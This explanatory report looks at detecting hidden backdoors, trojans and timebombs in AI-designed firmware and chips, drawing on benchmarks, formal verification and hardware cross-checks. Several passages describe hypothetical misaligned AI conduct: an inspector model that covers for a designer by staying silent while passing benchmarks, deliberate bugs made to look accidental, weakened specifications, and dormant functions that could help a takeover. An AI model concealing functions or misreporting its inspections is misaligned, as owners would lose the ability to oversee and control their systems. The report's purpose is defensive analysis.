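Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor in the web server lighttpd within five minutes. The backdoor ran any command placed in an undocumented part of a web request. The agent listed the operating-system functions that the program used, noticed one that runs commands, and traced it to a function whose name was still readable and included the words "check debug header". Someone trying to hide the backdoor would probably have removed or changed that name.

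Claude Opus 4.6 missed a similar backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that gives out network addresses. Quesma had added seven lines that ran commands contained in a network packet. The model found the right function and noted that it ran commands, but treated this as part of a legitimate dnsmasq feature for running scripts. It never checked where the commands came from. Its familiarity with the real program seems to have made the mistake easier to make. The model identified the backdoor in other attempts.

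Quesma publishes the results of each task separately. The table shows results for five tasks: *dnsmasq backdoor detect*, *dnsmasq backdoor detect syscall obfuscated*, *lighttpd Multiple-Binary Timebomb Detection*, *sozu timebomb multiple binaries detect* and *dropbear brokenauth2 detect*. Some models appear more than once, at different effort settings.

| Hidden function | Program and language | Result |
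|---|---|---|
| Runs commands from a network packet | dnsmasq, C | Five models found it every time, at least two never did |
| The same function, disguised | dnsmasq, C | The best model found it in 67% of attempts, most never did |
| Stops the program after a set date | lighttpd, C | Four entries found it every time |
| Stops the program after a set date | Sozu, Rust | None of 23 entries ever found it |
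| Accepts a wrong password | Dropbear, C | None of 16 models ever found it |

The two date locks do the same thing, much like the one in the Polish train, so the difference between them probably comes from the programming language. Grabowski and colleagues report that the free tools handle C well but have trouble with Rust. They left out programs written in Go. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one and then gave wrong results, while the commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it correctly in five minutes.

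The Dropbear backdoor was hard to find for a different reason. The code that handles a failed login records it as successful, without running a command or containing any suspicious text, so an agent has to understand the login procedure to see that anything is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 spent an average of 93 minutes and about $10 on each attempt without finding it. Grabowski and colleagues saw agents search for well-known keywords or read functions more or less at random, whereas an experienced analyst would start with the parts that process outside input.

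### Why most flags would be wrong

A company that scanned all its software with such an agent would mostly get false alarms, because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose that one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the agent has Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores. Among 1,000 programs, it has a 49% chance of flagging the bad one and will wrongly flag about 17% of the other 999, or 170. The chance that a flagged program really has a backdoor is

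(0.49 × 1) ÷ (0.49 × 1 + 0.17 × 999) ≈ 0.0029, or about 0.3%.

If a specialist needed a day to examine each flagged program, the 170 would take about eight months. The work might go faster, since the agent also points to a particular function. At the 0.001% false positive rate that Grabowski and colleagues want, about 98% of flags would be correct, even if the agent still missed half of the backdoors.

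A clean report isn't worth much either. It would lower the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.06%.

False alarms also vary a lot between models. In Quesma's *dnsmasq backdoor detect negative*, which uses the unaltered program, 15 entries passed every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time. Gemini 3 Pro had also found the command backdoor every time in the altered version, so a user could not tell from its yes-or-no answer which version it had examined, and only the location it gave was useful. In one case, it described in detail how dnsmasq turned a setting into a command, although the program does not do this. GPT-5, by contrast, passed the clean test every time but found only 2% of the backdoors overall, so an agent that always answered "no" would have done almost as well.

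### Newer models and harder programs

Quesma's ranking includes no model newer than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. For later models, the best evidence comes from SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in August.

Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could recognise them from its training data. The programs average about 17,000 lines. Spence and colleagues made 262 versions by compiling the programs in different ways and adding protections to many of the copies to make the code harder to analyse. An agent has six tasks on each version, and software grades the answers.

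GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks on 31.5% of the versions that Spence and colleagues graded, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 26.9%. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), a ranking based on the same benchmark, breaks down GPT-5.6 Sol's results by type of program.

| Type of program | What the agent has to do | Average tasks completed, out of 6 | All six completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Write a program that can communicate with the server | 4.42 | 66% |
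| File format | Decode archives and reproduce the method that made them | 4.16 | 44% |
| Game | Trigger hidden behaviours that normal play never reaches | 3.52 | 0% |
| Malware | Undo the damage without harming the user's own data | 2.06 | 8% |
| Firmware | Take control of a locked device | 5.00 | 83% |

The firmware result is encouraging, but it covers five of the six versions, apparently without the added protections. Analysing each of the five cost about $12 to $27. The games come closest to a search for hidden functionality, and GPT-5.6 Sol never found everything in any one game, although it had been told that there was something to find.

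The protections reduced its average score from 4.69 to 2.50. Removing the names of functions and variables also made the agents perform worse, while compiler optimisations, which usually make a human analyst's work harder, had little effect. Spence and colleagues infer that the agents depend more on names than on following the code's instructions. This would be a serious weakness in an inspector, because whoever writes the code also chooses the names.

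OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra did far better. With its restrictions on cybersecurity work turned off and no limit on spending, it solved 99.2% of the versions in at least one of four attempts, and the protections barely lowered its score. The poor results of early 2026 are therefore largely out of date as a guide to what a model can work out. But the grading program could check which attempt was right, and Spence and colleagues say that picking out the right one without such a check is still an unsolved problem. If the four attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 70% per attempt would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.3^4 is about 99.2%. SRE-Bench also doesn't measure how often a model reports a hidden function in a clean program.

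Outside inspectors may not be able to use a model on those terms. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reports that for a short time in June 2026, access to the strongest models of two providers required clearance from the US government. During that time, a train workshop in Poland might have had to wait for clearance before using those models.

Commercial firmware tools use AI more cautiously. Security Today's *ONEKEY Launches AI Agent for Automated Firmware Security Analysis* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about the results of a conventional firmware scan, including lists of components and known vulnerabilities. Basing the answers on a scan should reduce invented findings, but the assistant can presumably provide little information about any function the scan missed.

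### Trojans in chip code

Chip companies can usually give an inspector readable RTL, at least for the parts they write themselves. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) describes how engineers already use language models to analyse designs and consider possible threats. The best published score for finding trojans in RTL with a language model is close to perfect, but the test was unusually favourable.

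*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) began with about 4,000 clean designs from public sources. GPT-4.1 wrote four trojans for each design: one that changed the circuit's function, one that leaked information, one that blocked service and one that reduced performance. This produced more than 17,000 infected designs. A language model trained on RTL then converted each module, and each line of code, into a list of numbers. A separate program learned from labelled examples which lists belonged to trojans.

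Xiao and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are trojans, and recall is the share of trojans that the detector flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

TrojanLoC scored 0.99 for whole modules and about 0.92 for single lines, where a perfect detector scores 1. The single-line score is an average of 0.96 for clean lines and 0.88 or 0.89 for trojan lines. Including a few neighbouring lines in the input helped considerably, because a trigger and its payload are often next to each other.

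The score for modules is high partly because about 80% of the modules contained trojans. A detector that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.89. The reported precision and recall, both 0.99, imply that TrojanLoC flagged about 4% of the clean modules. At that rate, if only one module in 1,000 had a trojan, as in the earlier example, TrojanLoC would flag about 40 clean modules for each trojan it found.

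The detector might do worse on new trojans for several reasons. It was trained and tested on the same four kinds of trojan, all written by GPT-4.1. Xiao and colleagues removed telltale comments and variable names, but GPT-4.1's code may have other patterns that the detector learned to recognise. The clean code came from public collections and textbooks, so the detector may partly have learned to tell GPT-4.1's code from everyone else's, which would be useless at a company where a model writes all the code. Infected versions of one circuit may also have appeared in both the training and the test data, the same problem as with the Trust-Hub collection.

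The modules were also short, averaging about 110 lines. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an engineer could read only the lines that the detector ranks as most suspicious, since the real trojan lines were consistently in the top 3% to 5%. This would save a lot of work, but the engineer would still have to read 30,000 to 50,000 lines in a million-line design.

VeriChat, from the University of Florida, is an assistant for engineers that can also run checks on a design. It answers questions using about 28,000 research papers and articles. It can also convert code into gates, write and run a simulation, and use a proof tool to look for violations of a rule. Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) say in *VeriChat* that the tool should support existing methods rather than replace them.

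Saha and colleagues demonstrated these checks on a small block of an encryption circuit. They had planted a trojan that would leak the key through a status light after receiving three particular bytes in a row. VeriChat identified seven memory elements that such a block doesn't need, wrote a test that set off the trojan, and on its third try confirmed the leak with the proof tool. But some of those memory elements had names like "trojan_armed", which made the search much easier. The trojan was also fairly easy to set off by chance, since a simulation with ten million random bytes would have had about a 45% chance of triggering it.

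Saha and colleagues also report that 87.73% of the factual claims in VeriChat's answers to 40 questions about hardware security were correct. This figure doesn't measure how well VeriChat detects trojans, which they tested on only this one circuit.

### Inspectors related to the designer

If a company uses one model to write its firmware and a copy of the same model to inspect it, the copy might overlook a hidden function because it has the same gaps in its knowledge. It might also notice the function and not report it, because it has the same goal as the model that wrote the firmware.

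The TrojanLoC experiments provide some reassurance about gaps in an inspector's knowledge. GPT-4.1 added the trojans on instruction, and Xiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, whether each module contained one. GPT-4o caught 94% of the trojans without special training, but GPT-4.1 had no reason to hide them from it.

Goals shared by the inspector and the designer are harder to test for. A company would normally evaluate an inspector on programs with known backdoors. A misaligned inspector could report every one of those, earning an excellent score, and keep quiet only about the function it wanted to protect. It wouldn't need to communicate with the designer, as long as it could recognise that the function served a goal they shared. All the benchmarks described here measure ability, so they provide almost no evidence about this possibility.

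Such an inspector's report might also look ordinary. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed the backdoor in dnsmasq as probably a legitimate script function. That was almost certainly an honest mistake, because the model flagged the same backdoor in other attempts, but an inspector covering for a designer could write the same thing. A company can reduce this risk by requiring the inspector to give evidence whenever it dismisses a suspicious item. For the dnsmasq backdoor, the company could have asked where the commands came from.

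A hidden function can also look like an accident. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PCBAKVPB · dnsmasq* (2026) describes a serious flaw that an unreleased Anthropic model found in the real dnsmasq. The program copies data from the network into a space that may be too small, a common programming error. Nothing suggests that anyone introduced the error on purpose. If an AI designer deliberately left such an error, an honest inspector could report it as a bug. The owner would then fix it but have no reason to suspect the rest of the designer's work.

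### What more inspectors would add

A company could instead use several inspectors from different developers. The table shows what would happen with inspectors that each find 49% of backdoors and wrongly flag 17% of clean programs, if their mistakes were independent. As before, one program in 1,000 has a backdoor.

| When the company investigates | Chance of catching the backdoor | Clean programs flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
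|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector, and it flags | 49% | 170 | 0.3% |
| Either of two flags | 74% | 311 | 0.2% |
| Both of two flag | 24% | 29 | 0.8% |
| Any of three flags | 87% | 428 | 0.2% |
| All three flag | 12% | 5 | 2.3% |

Investigating every flag catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms. Requiring inspectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors, and it would let a single dishonest inspector block an investigation by staying silent. A company that worries about shared goals should therefore investigate every flag, which is practical only if each inspector rarely raises a false alarm. GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting has a slightly lower detection rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but would be a better choice for this.

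Models sometimes find backdoors that other models miss. Claude Opus 4.6 found the command backdoor in dnsmasq in two thirds of its attempts, while Grok 4.1 Fast never found it. In Quesma's *Sozu Multi-Architecture Backdoor Detection*, Grok 4.1 Fast found the backdoor in two thirds of its attempts, at about two cents per attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

No combination of the 16 models would have found the Dropbear backdoor, although they came from seven companies. As with two shutdown channels, the benefit of adding a second inspector depends on how many failures have a common cause. That cause can be the inspectors' tools rather than the models. All 23 entries that missed the date lock in Sozu had the same free tools, so giving one inspector a commercial decompiler might have helped more than adding another model.

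Like the older circuit-analysis tools, an AI inspector is less useful if the designer can test designs against it. Grabowski and colleagues therefore recommend private models for defence, and a company might accept a somewhat weaker inspector if it can be kept private.

If one model writes all of a company's programs, it might put backdoors in most of them or in none, rather than in one in 1,000. Inspecting more programs would then help. If ten had backdoors and an inspector had an independent 49% chance of finding each, it would miss all ten only about one time in 800. But if the model used the same trick every time and the inspector never noticed that trick, inspecting more programs wouldn't help.

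A company can use a finding from an inspector it doesn't trust if the inspector shows how to trigger the hidden function. In SRE-Bench's games, a separate program replays the agent's moves to check whether the hidden behaviour appears, and VeriChat's simulation served the same purpose. Gemini 3 Pro's invented backdoor would have failed such a test within minutes. Some real findings would fail too, for instance if the inspector had found the code but couldn't work out the trigger. If the inspector reports nothing, the company has nothing to replay and must either trust the inspector or check the program some other way.

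## Proofs and cross-checks that replace review

An owner who trusts no inspector can still ask for evidence that a simple machine can check. A designer, human or AI, can supply a mathematical proof about the design, or build a chip that outputs a proof with each result. The owner can also prevent a chip from detecting that it is being tested, or compare the outputs of two unrelated tools. These methods don't require anyone to understand the whole design, but the owner always has to trust some smaller part of the system.

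### What a proof about a circuit covers

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification. Chip companies often use a proof of equivalence, which shows that two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist, give the same outputs for every input. The software turns the question of whether any input makes the outputs differ into a logical formula, then either finds such an input or proves that none exists, without trying the inputs one by one. It is therefore likely to expose a trojan that is in only one of the descriptions, even one with a 64-bit trigger that would take centuries to find by testing. It doesn't reveal a trojan that is in both, because the two descriptions still match.

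An owner without a trusted version has to write down what the design should do, and a trojan can hide in whatever the owner leaves out. Suppose an encryption block has two outputs, called "result" and "ready", and the specification consists of one rule:

if ready = 1, then result = the message encrypted with the key.

A circuit could obey this rule and still put the secret key on the result wires whenever ready is 0. The proof would succeed because the rule doesn't apply then. Engineers often leave such cases open on purpose because it lets the design tools use fewer gates.

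The owner could add a rule that result must be 0 whenever ready is 0. A circuit could obey both rules and still take ten clock ticks to encrypt a message if the first bit of the key is 0 and eleven if it is 1, so anyone who timed it would learn that bit. It could also obey both rules but stop setting ready to 1 after three years. Requiring ready to become 1 exactly ten ticks after each request would exclude both circuits, but someone would have to think of adding that rule.

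A proof about information flow can catch leaks that nobody has thought of. The tool takes two copies of the circuit that receive the same messages but hold different keys, and tries to prove that a chosen output is identical in both at every tick. The circuit that takes ten or eleven ticks would fail this check on the ready output. But the engineer has to exempt the result output, because different keys should produce different encrypted messages, and a trojan might use that exemption. Many encryption methods add a random number and send it along with the message, and if the specification allows any number, the trojan could choose one that encodes part of the key. Ordinary proofs of this kind also leave out power consumption and radio emissions, which can carry secrets.

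The rule for an off-switch is easier to write. For example, the motor output must be 0 one tick after the stop input becomes 1. To prove this, the tool shows that the controller starts in a safe condition and that each tick preserves that condition. The proof accounts for a timer set to go off in three years without simulating three years of operation. It would cover only the controller's output, so physical tests are still needed to detect a sticking valve.

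Complete proofs become harder as circuits grow. Two 128-bit inputs to an arithmetic unit have 2^256 possible combinations. In *Scalability Matters*, Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler handle one instruction at a time and use the public RISC-V specification to define what it should do. They show that the effort then grows at a manageable rate as the inputs get longer, and they verified an open-source unit at 32, 64 and 128 bits. Their proofs cover only the part of a processor that does arithmetic. The hidden login that King and colleagues built used the cache and a privileged mode, so a proof about the arithmetic would not have ruled it out.

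### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proving anything about a large program took experts years, and few companies could afford it. AI can now write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it hardly matters if the AI makes things up, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker should protect against a dishonest AI for the same reason, as long as the AI has to prove the statement the owner cares about.

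Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, which covers the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the startup Theorem, and Claude wrote the proofs. The libraries belong to a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of random inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of those tests into mathematical statements. For 239 of the test programs, Claude proved that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the proof code at a billion lines. Nobody could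 read that much, but a proof checker called Rocq checked it.

These proofs exclude one way of hiding a function. If an AI deliberately left a memory error in the tested code and made it look like an ordinary bug, it could not also produce a valid proof that no such error exists. But the proofs don't establish that the programs give the right answers. The Dropbear backdoor, which none of the models in Quesma's test found, accepts a wrong password without crashing, so a no-crash proof would not exclude it. Such a proof would also not exclude a library that hides a secret in the colours of a picture. It would presumably exclude an endless loop, because the program has to exit, but it might not exclude a long delay. The proofs also assume a simplified RISC-V computer running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread, so the program does one thing at a time.

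Google DeepMind has proved properties that a backdoor is more likely to violate. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) studied libsignal, the code that implements the Signal messaging app's encryption. Their agents proved, among other things, authentication, which prevents a stranger from posing as a contact, and forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone steals the current keys. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on only about 26,000 trusted ones, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor carries out each instruction. Reviewers need to read only the trusted lines, though this would still take one person 130 hours at 200 lines an hour.

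An AI agent helped to write those specifications too, under human guidance. A misaligned AI would probably have its best chance of hiding something there, because the checker cannot distinguish a rule with a gap from a complete one. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an honest mistake of this kind, in which an error in the trusted definitions made a theorem weaker than the company intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, although the weaker one would have been easier. A misaligned model could have proved the weaker one and not mentioned the error. The company's staff found most of the project's problems only after building a tool to audit it.

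*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that the difficult part is now choosing the specification and the model of the system, rather than writing the proof. An owner can test a specification by planting a harmless trojan in a copy of the design and seeing whether the proof fails, but this works only for the kinds of trojan the owner thinks of.

For processors designed by AI, the evidence is much thinner. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) says AI verified that processor end to end, but chip designers use "verification" for simulation as well as for proof. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), the agents tested each proposed change against a software model of the chip. Their first specification, 141 pages long, contained many physically impossible numbers, and the team deleted it. The agents also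 added a feature nobody had asked for, which lets idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbours or switch off if there is none. The feature is useful and nobody concealed it, but a specification written beforehand would not have mentioned it.

Frostbite has a new instruction set, so there is no independent description of what its instructions should do. An agent from the startup Verkor.io designed a RISC-V processor in 12 hours. That processor would be easier to check, because people had already written the RISC-V specification. There seems to be no published proof that either processor does only what its owners asked for.

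### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A proof about a design also assumes that the factory builds what the design describes. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme that avoids this assumption by checking every result the finished chip produces. A fast ASIC (a chip made for one task) from an advanced but untrusted factory does the calculation. This chip, the prover, must also respond to queries from a second chip, the verifier, which uses the responses to check the result. The verifier can be slow, so the owner can have it made at an older factory that they trust.

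Staying dormant doesn't help a trojan much here, because the verifier will almost certainly reject the first result it changes, even if that happens years after the sale. Unlike a comparison under a microscope, the scheme doesn't need an honest blueprint of the fast chip, so an AI could design that chip without anyone reviewing it.

The owner first writes the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, in which every number is a remainder after division by a large prime, p. The verifier then checks the result in three steps:

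1. It combines all the outputs into one number, using random weights that the prover could not have predicted.
2. It asks the prover a series of questions that turn the claim about this number into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this for each layer.
3. It reaches a claim about the original input, which it already has, and checks that claim itself.

A false claim can survive the questions only by luck. Suppose the prover must send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the number it claimed. The true formula is x² + 2x + 3, which gives 3 + 6 = 9. If the prover claimed 10, it must send a different formula, such as x² + 3x + 3, which gives 3 + 7 = 10. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and asks for the formula's value there. The false formula gives 43 and the true one gives 38, so the prover is now making another false claim. These two formulas agree only at x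 = 0, and any two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of x. When p is large, the verifier is very unlikely to pick one of those values.

Over the whole calculation, the probability of accepting a wrong result is less than

(log₂ of the number of outputs + 5 × layers × log₂ of the gates per layer) ÷ p.

For a circuit with 20 layers of 1,024 gates and 1,024 outputs, and a prime close to 2^61, this limit is 1,010 ÷ 2^61, or about one in 2.3 quadrillion. It holds however much computing power the prover has.

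In earlier systems of this general kind, the prover had to do at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself required, and usually more than ten million times as much. Wahby and colleagues designed Zebra around a protocol that suits hardware. They compare it with the obvious alternative of doing the whole calculation on a trusted but outdated chip. Zebra is more efficient only if the prover's chip factory is more than a decade ahead of the verifier's and the calculation fits naturally into tens of thousands of additions and multiplications.

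One such task is the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. Zebra roughly breaks even at 1,024 points and is two to three times better on larger transforms. It is also about twice as good at running several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications at once, a common step in encryption. The scheme handles comparisons, single-bit operations and memory lookups badly, so it would be a poor choice for most control programs or a general-purpose processor.

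The verifier also needs data prepared in advance, so the operator must periodically receive a preloaded hard drive. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* that estimates of the resources verifiable ASICs need had ignored this preparation.

The owner still has to trust the verifier, the prepared data, whoever connects the two chips and the description of the calculation. If an AI put a backdoor into that description, the prover would produce a valid proof of the backdoored calculation's result. The scheme also assumes that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, which may require a separate power supply and shielding. Wahby and colleagues treat covert channels as a separate problem.

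The proof covers the result's correctness but not its timing, so a prover could sabotage a machine by answering late or not at all. The owner can guard against both with a time limit and a kill switch on the verifier's side, which Wahby and colleagues suggest for a prover that gives wrong answers or none. This should also deal with a prover that won't stop, but the machine would then have to manage without the prover's results.

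### Chips that cannot recognise a test

A less demanding approach is to use ordinary tests but prevent the chip from telling them apart from real use. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) gives a general method for converting a circuit into one that can be tested this way. A small trusted circuit, the master, splits each input into pieces that look random and sends them to separate chips. For example, it could send a 0 by giving two chips the same random bit and a 1 by giving them opposite bits, so that neither chip can tell from its own bit which was sent. The chips calculate with the pieces, and the master combines their answers.

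A secret number in the input can no longer trigger a trojan, because no chip receives the whole input. A trojan can still count its runs and misbehave on, say, the 5,000th, so the owner keeps the number of tests secret.

The calculation is simple for a single device. Suppose the owner picks a number of tests at random from T possibilities, 0 to T − 1, runs that many, and then uses the device n times. A trojan that first misbehaves on run k passes the tests and causes harm only if the number of tests was between k − n and k − 1. At most n of the T possibilities are in that range, so

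probability of a failure in use ≤ n ÷ T.

With up to a million tests and 1,000 uses, this probability is at most one in 1,000, whatever k the trojan's author chose. The owner can lower it by using several copies, testing each a different secret number of times, and accepting the majority's answer. With five copies, at least three have to fail for the majority to be wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability of this is at most 10 × (1/1,000)³, or one in 100 million.

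| Uses ÷ maximum number of tests | Copies | Probability of a wrong majority, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 3 | about 1 in 330,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1/10 | 5 | 1 in 100 |
| 1/10 | 21 | about 1 in 280,000 |

Dziembowski and colleagues call this effect testing amplification. The version here is simplified. Their full proof is more delicate, and in 2020 they corrected the statement of one of its theorems.

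Even in the last row, the owner has to allow for ten times as many tests as uses. That is easy for a chip that signs a few software updates a year. A processor that runs constantly for a year could need up to ten years of tests at the same speed. The owner could test the chips again after each short period of use, but the chips would then spend most of their time being tested.

The method assumes that the chips can't exchange messages with each other or with anyone outside, and that tests and real use are physically alike. The limit would not apply to a trojan that reacts to temperature or a radio signal. The owner also has to trust the master and know the correct answers to the tests. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues confirm in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* that some trusted gates are unavoidable, but the method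 allows for all the manufacturers of the other parts working together. Copies of one AI model could therefore design all the untrusted chips. Unlike duplicate shutdown channels, these chips don't need separate designers, because the protection comes from test numbers that the designer doesn't know.

This would make the method attractive for an off-switch. If the chips calculate whether to stop a machine, no chip can distinguish a real emergency from a drill, and the limit in the table applies to a refusal to stop. The method mainly addresses timers, and the owner can treat a late answer as a wrong one. A trojan also has more difficulty using covert channels, because each chip holds only pieces of a secret that are meaningless on their own. If the chips can transmit by radio, an eavesdropper might still combine the pieces.

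### A compiler that hides its own changes

Engineers prepare all of these designs with software, and that software can be compromised too. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a password that the compiler's author knows. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both hidden functions to the new compiler.

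The author can then delete the hidden functions from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the old one will still add the password. An AI working on the software that turns RTL into a netlist could use the same trick to alter every chip design the software processes, including designs made by people.

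David Wheeler, a computer security researcher, published a way to detect this in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. The owner needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler with a different origin. The procedure is:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. Call the result X.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

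X will not look like the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates code differently. But if the suspect compiler is clean, X should behave like it, since both carry out the same source code. They should therefore produce identical output when they compile that source, so Y should match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's hidden functions, it will have added them to itself when it compiled its own source. X will not have added them to Y, so Y will differ from the suspect compiler.

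The method works only if the suspect compiler was built with itself and produces the same output every time, without adding things like the current date. Wheeler tried it on a small C compiler and later on GCC, which is large and widely used. The second compiler can be slow and can even contain trojans, as long as they don't add the same hidden functions. A compiler from before AI wrote code might be a good choice. If copies of one model wrote both compilers, a match would be much weaker evidence.

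A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. Somebody could still have written a covert channel, a timer or a faulty off-switch into the source, as happened with Volkswagen's defeat device. Wheeler's method is still useful because it lets the owner apply a review of the source to the program that runs. A chip company could do something similar with two independent synthesis tools, but their netlists would differ, so it would need to prove them equivalent instead of comparing them byte for byte.

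The newest proofs are about machine code. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that such proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Leip's group proved how a complete Linux program behaves on x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. The proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal are also about machine code. If a compiler had added a secret password to a login program, nobody could prove that the resulting machine code accepts only the owner's passwords.

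The owner would still have to trust the proof checker, which somebody also compiled. But a checker is small, so the owner could get two from different authors and run them on unrelated computers. The proofs also hold only if the processor follows its manual. The Leon3 with the hidden login didn't follow its manual, so the attacker could still have got in even if the login program had been proved correct.

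## Whether inspection could reveal preparation for a takeover

Proofs and cross-checks cover one device at a time. An AI that wanted to take control from people would need many devices, including data centres to run on, robots for physical work and factories to make more of both. A company that only wanted to earn money would need the same things. The concern is that an AI could run such a buildout at a profit for years while hidden functions in the equipment determined who could ultimately control it.

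Suppose a company lets AI design its warehouse robots, their chips and the service that updates them. An inspector who visits the factory, counts the robots and reads the electricity meter would correctly conclude that the company makes robots. These checks would not reveal an off-switch that stops working for the owner after a certain message, or a second key that the update service accepts. The hidden login that King and colleagues built increased a processor's gate count by less than 0.1%. An addition of that size would not show in the company's purchases of steel, chips or power.

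Nobody has publicly reported an AI hiding functions in chips, firmware or industrial control systems to prepare for a takeover. The scenario requires an AI that aims for a takeover, does most of the design work, and keeps its additions dormant in many products at once. It also requires that people cannot check the AI's designs well enough to find those additions, and AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether people can.

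### Checking a design and producing one

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could not check, before using it, any AI output capable of achieving a "pivotal act", his term for a step big enough to end the danger from unsafe AI. He says the AI would consider options that people don't think of, and its plan would work through parts of the world that they only partly understand. If people could foresee every effect of the plan, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design of an air conditioner. However long they studied it, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

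This claim is about very powerful AI and very consequential plans, so it doesn't rule out checking a motor controller. Yudkowsky allows that even a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. Digital logic is far more complicated, but its rules are known, and a valid proof about a circuit holds however clever the designer was. The thirteenth-century comparison fits Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit better, because that circuit relied on physical side effects.

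In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in virtually every field of practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. He mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, but some of the methods already described support him. For example, a small program can check a billion lines of proof that no person could read, and a slow chip can check the results of a fast one.

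AI can also help people check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that people are bad at finding all the bugs in code. If a model flags a possible bug and gives an input that triggers it, a person can judge much more easily whether the bug is real. This doesn't help if the model doesn't report a hidden function.

Checking a design can also take too much work even if it is easier than producing one. If a thorough check took a tenth of the 500 years of engineering work that go into a 7-nanometre chip, it would still take 50. A company whose AI produced a hundred such designs a year would then need 5,000 engineers to check them. The tenth is a guess, and it is probably too low for hidden functions. Experience of checking being easier than producing comes mostly from ordinary research, where people were trying to make something good. A reviewer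 looking for a concealed function has to rule out every place it could be.

### An air conditioner with one hose

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that people often miss serious flaws even in products they use every day. His example is a one-hose portable air conditioner that was top-rated on Amazon. Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) explains that a good unit has two hoses, one to draw in outside air and one to blow it back out with the room's heat. The one-hose unit blows out air from the room, which lowers the pressure slightly, so warm air leaks in from outside. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and don't blame it for the warm air elsewhere.

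Several people objected, Christiano among them. He estimated the share of the cooling that the leak undoes as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

This is a little under a fifth when it is 32°C outside, 27°C inside and the exhaust is at 54°C. He put the actual loss at 25% to 30%, and cited official efficiency ratings and a test by the review site Wirecutter that found little difference between one hose and two. Wentworth then checked how both had measured it. Wirecutter had taken temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outside air was only 1.6°C warmer than the room, when a leak does little harm.

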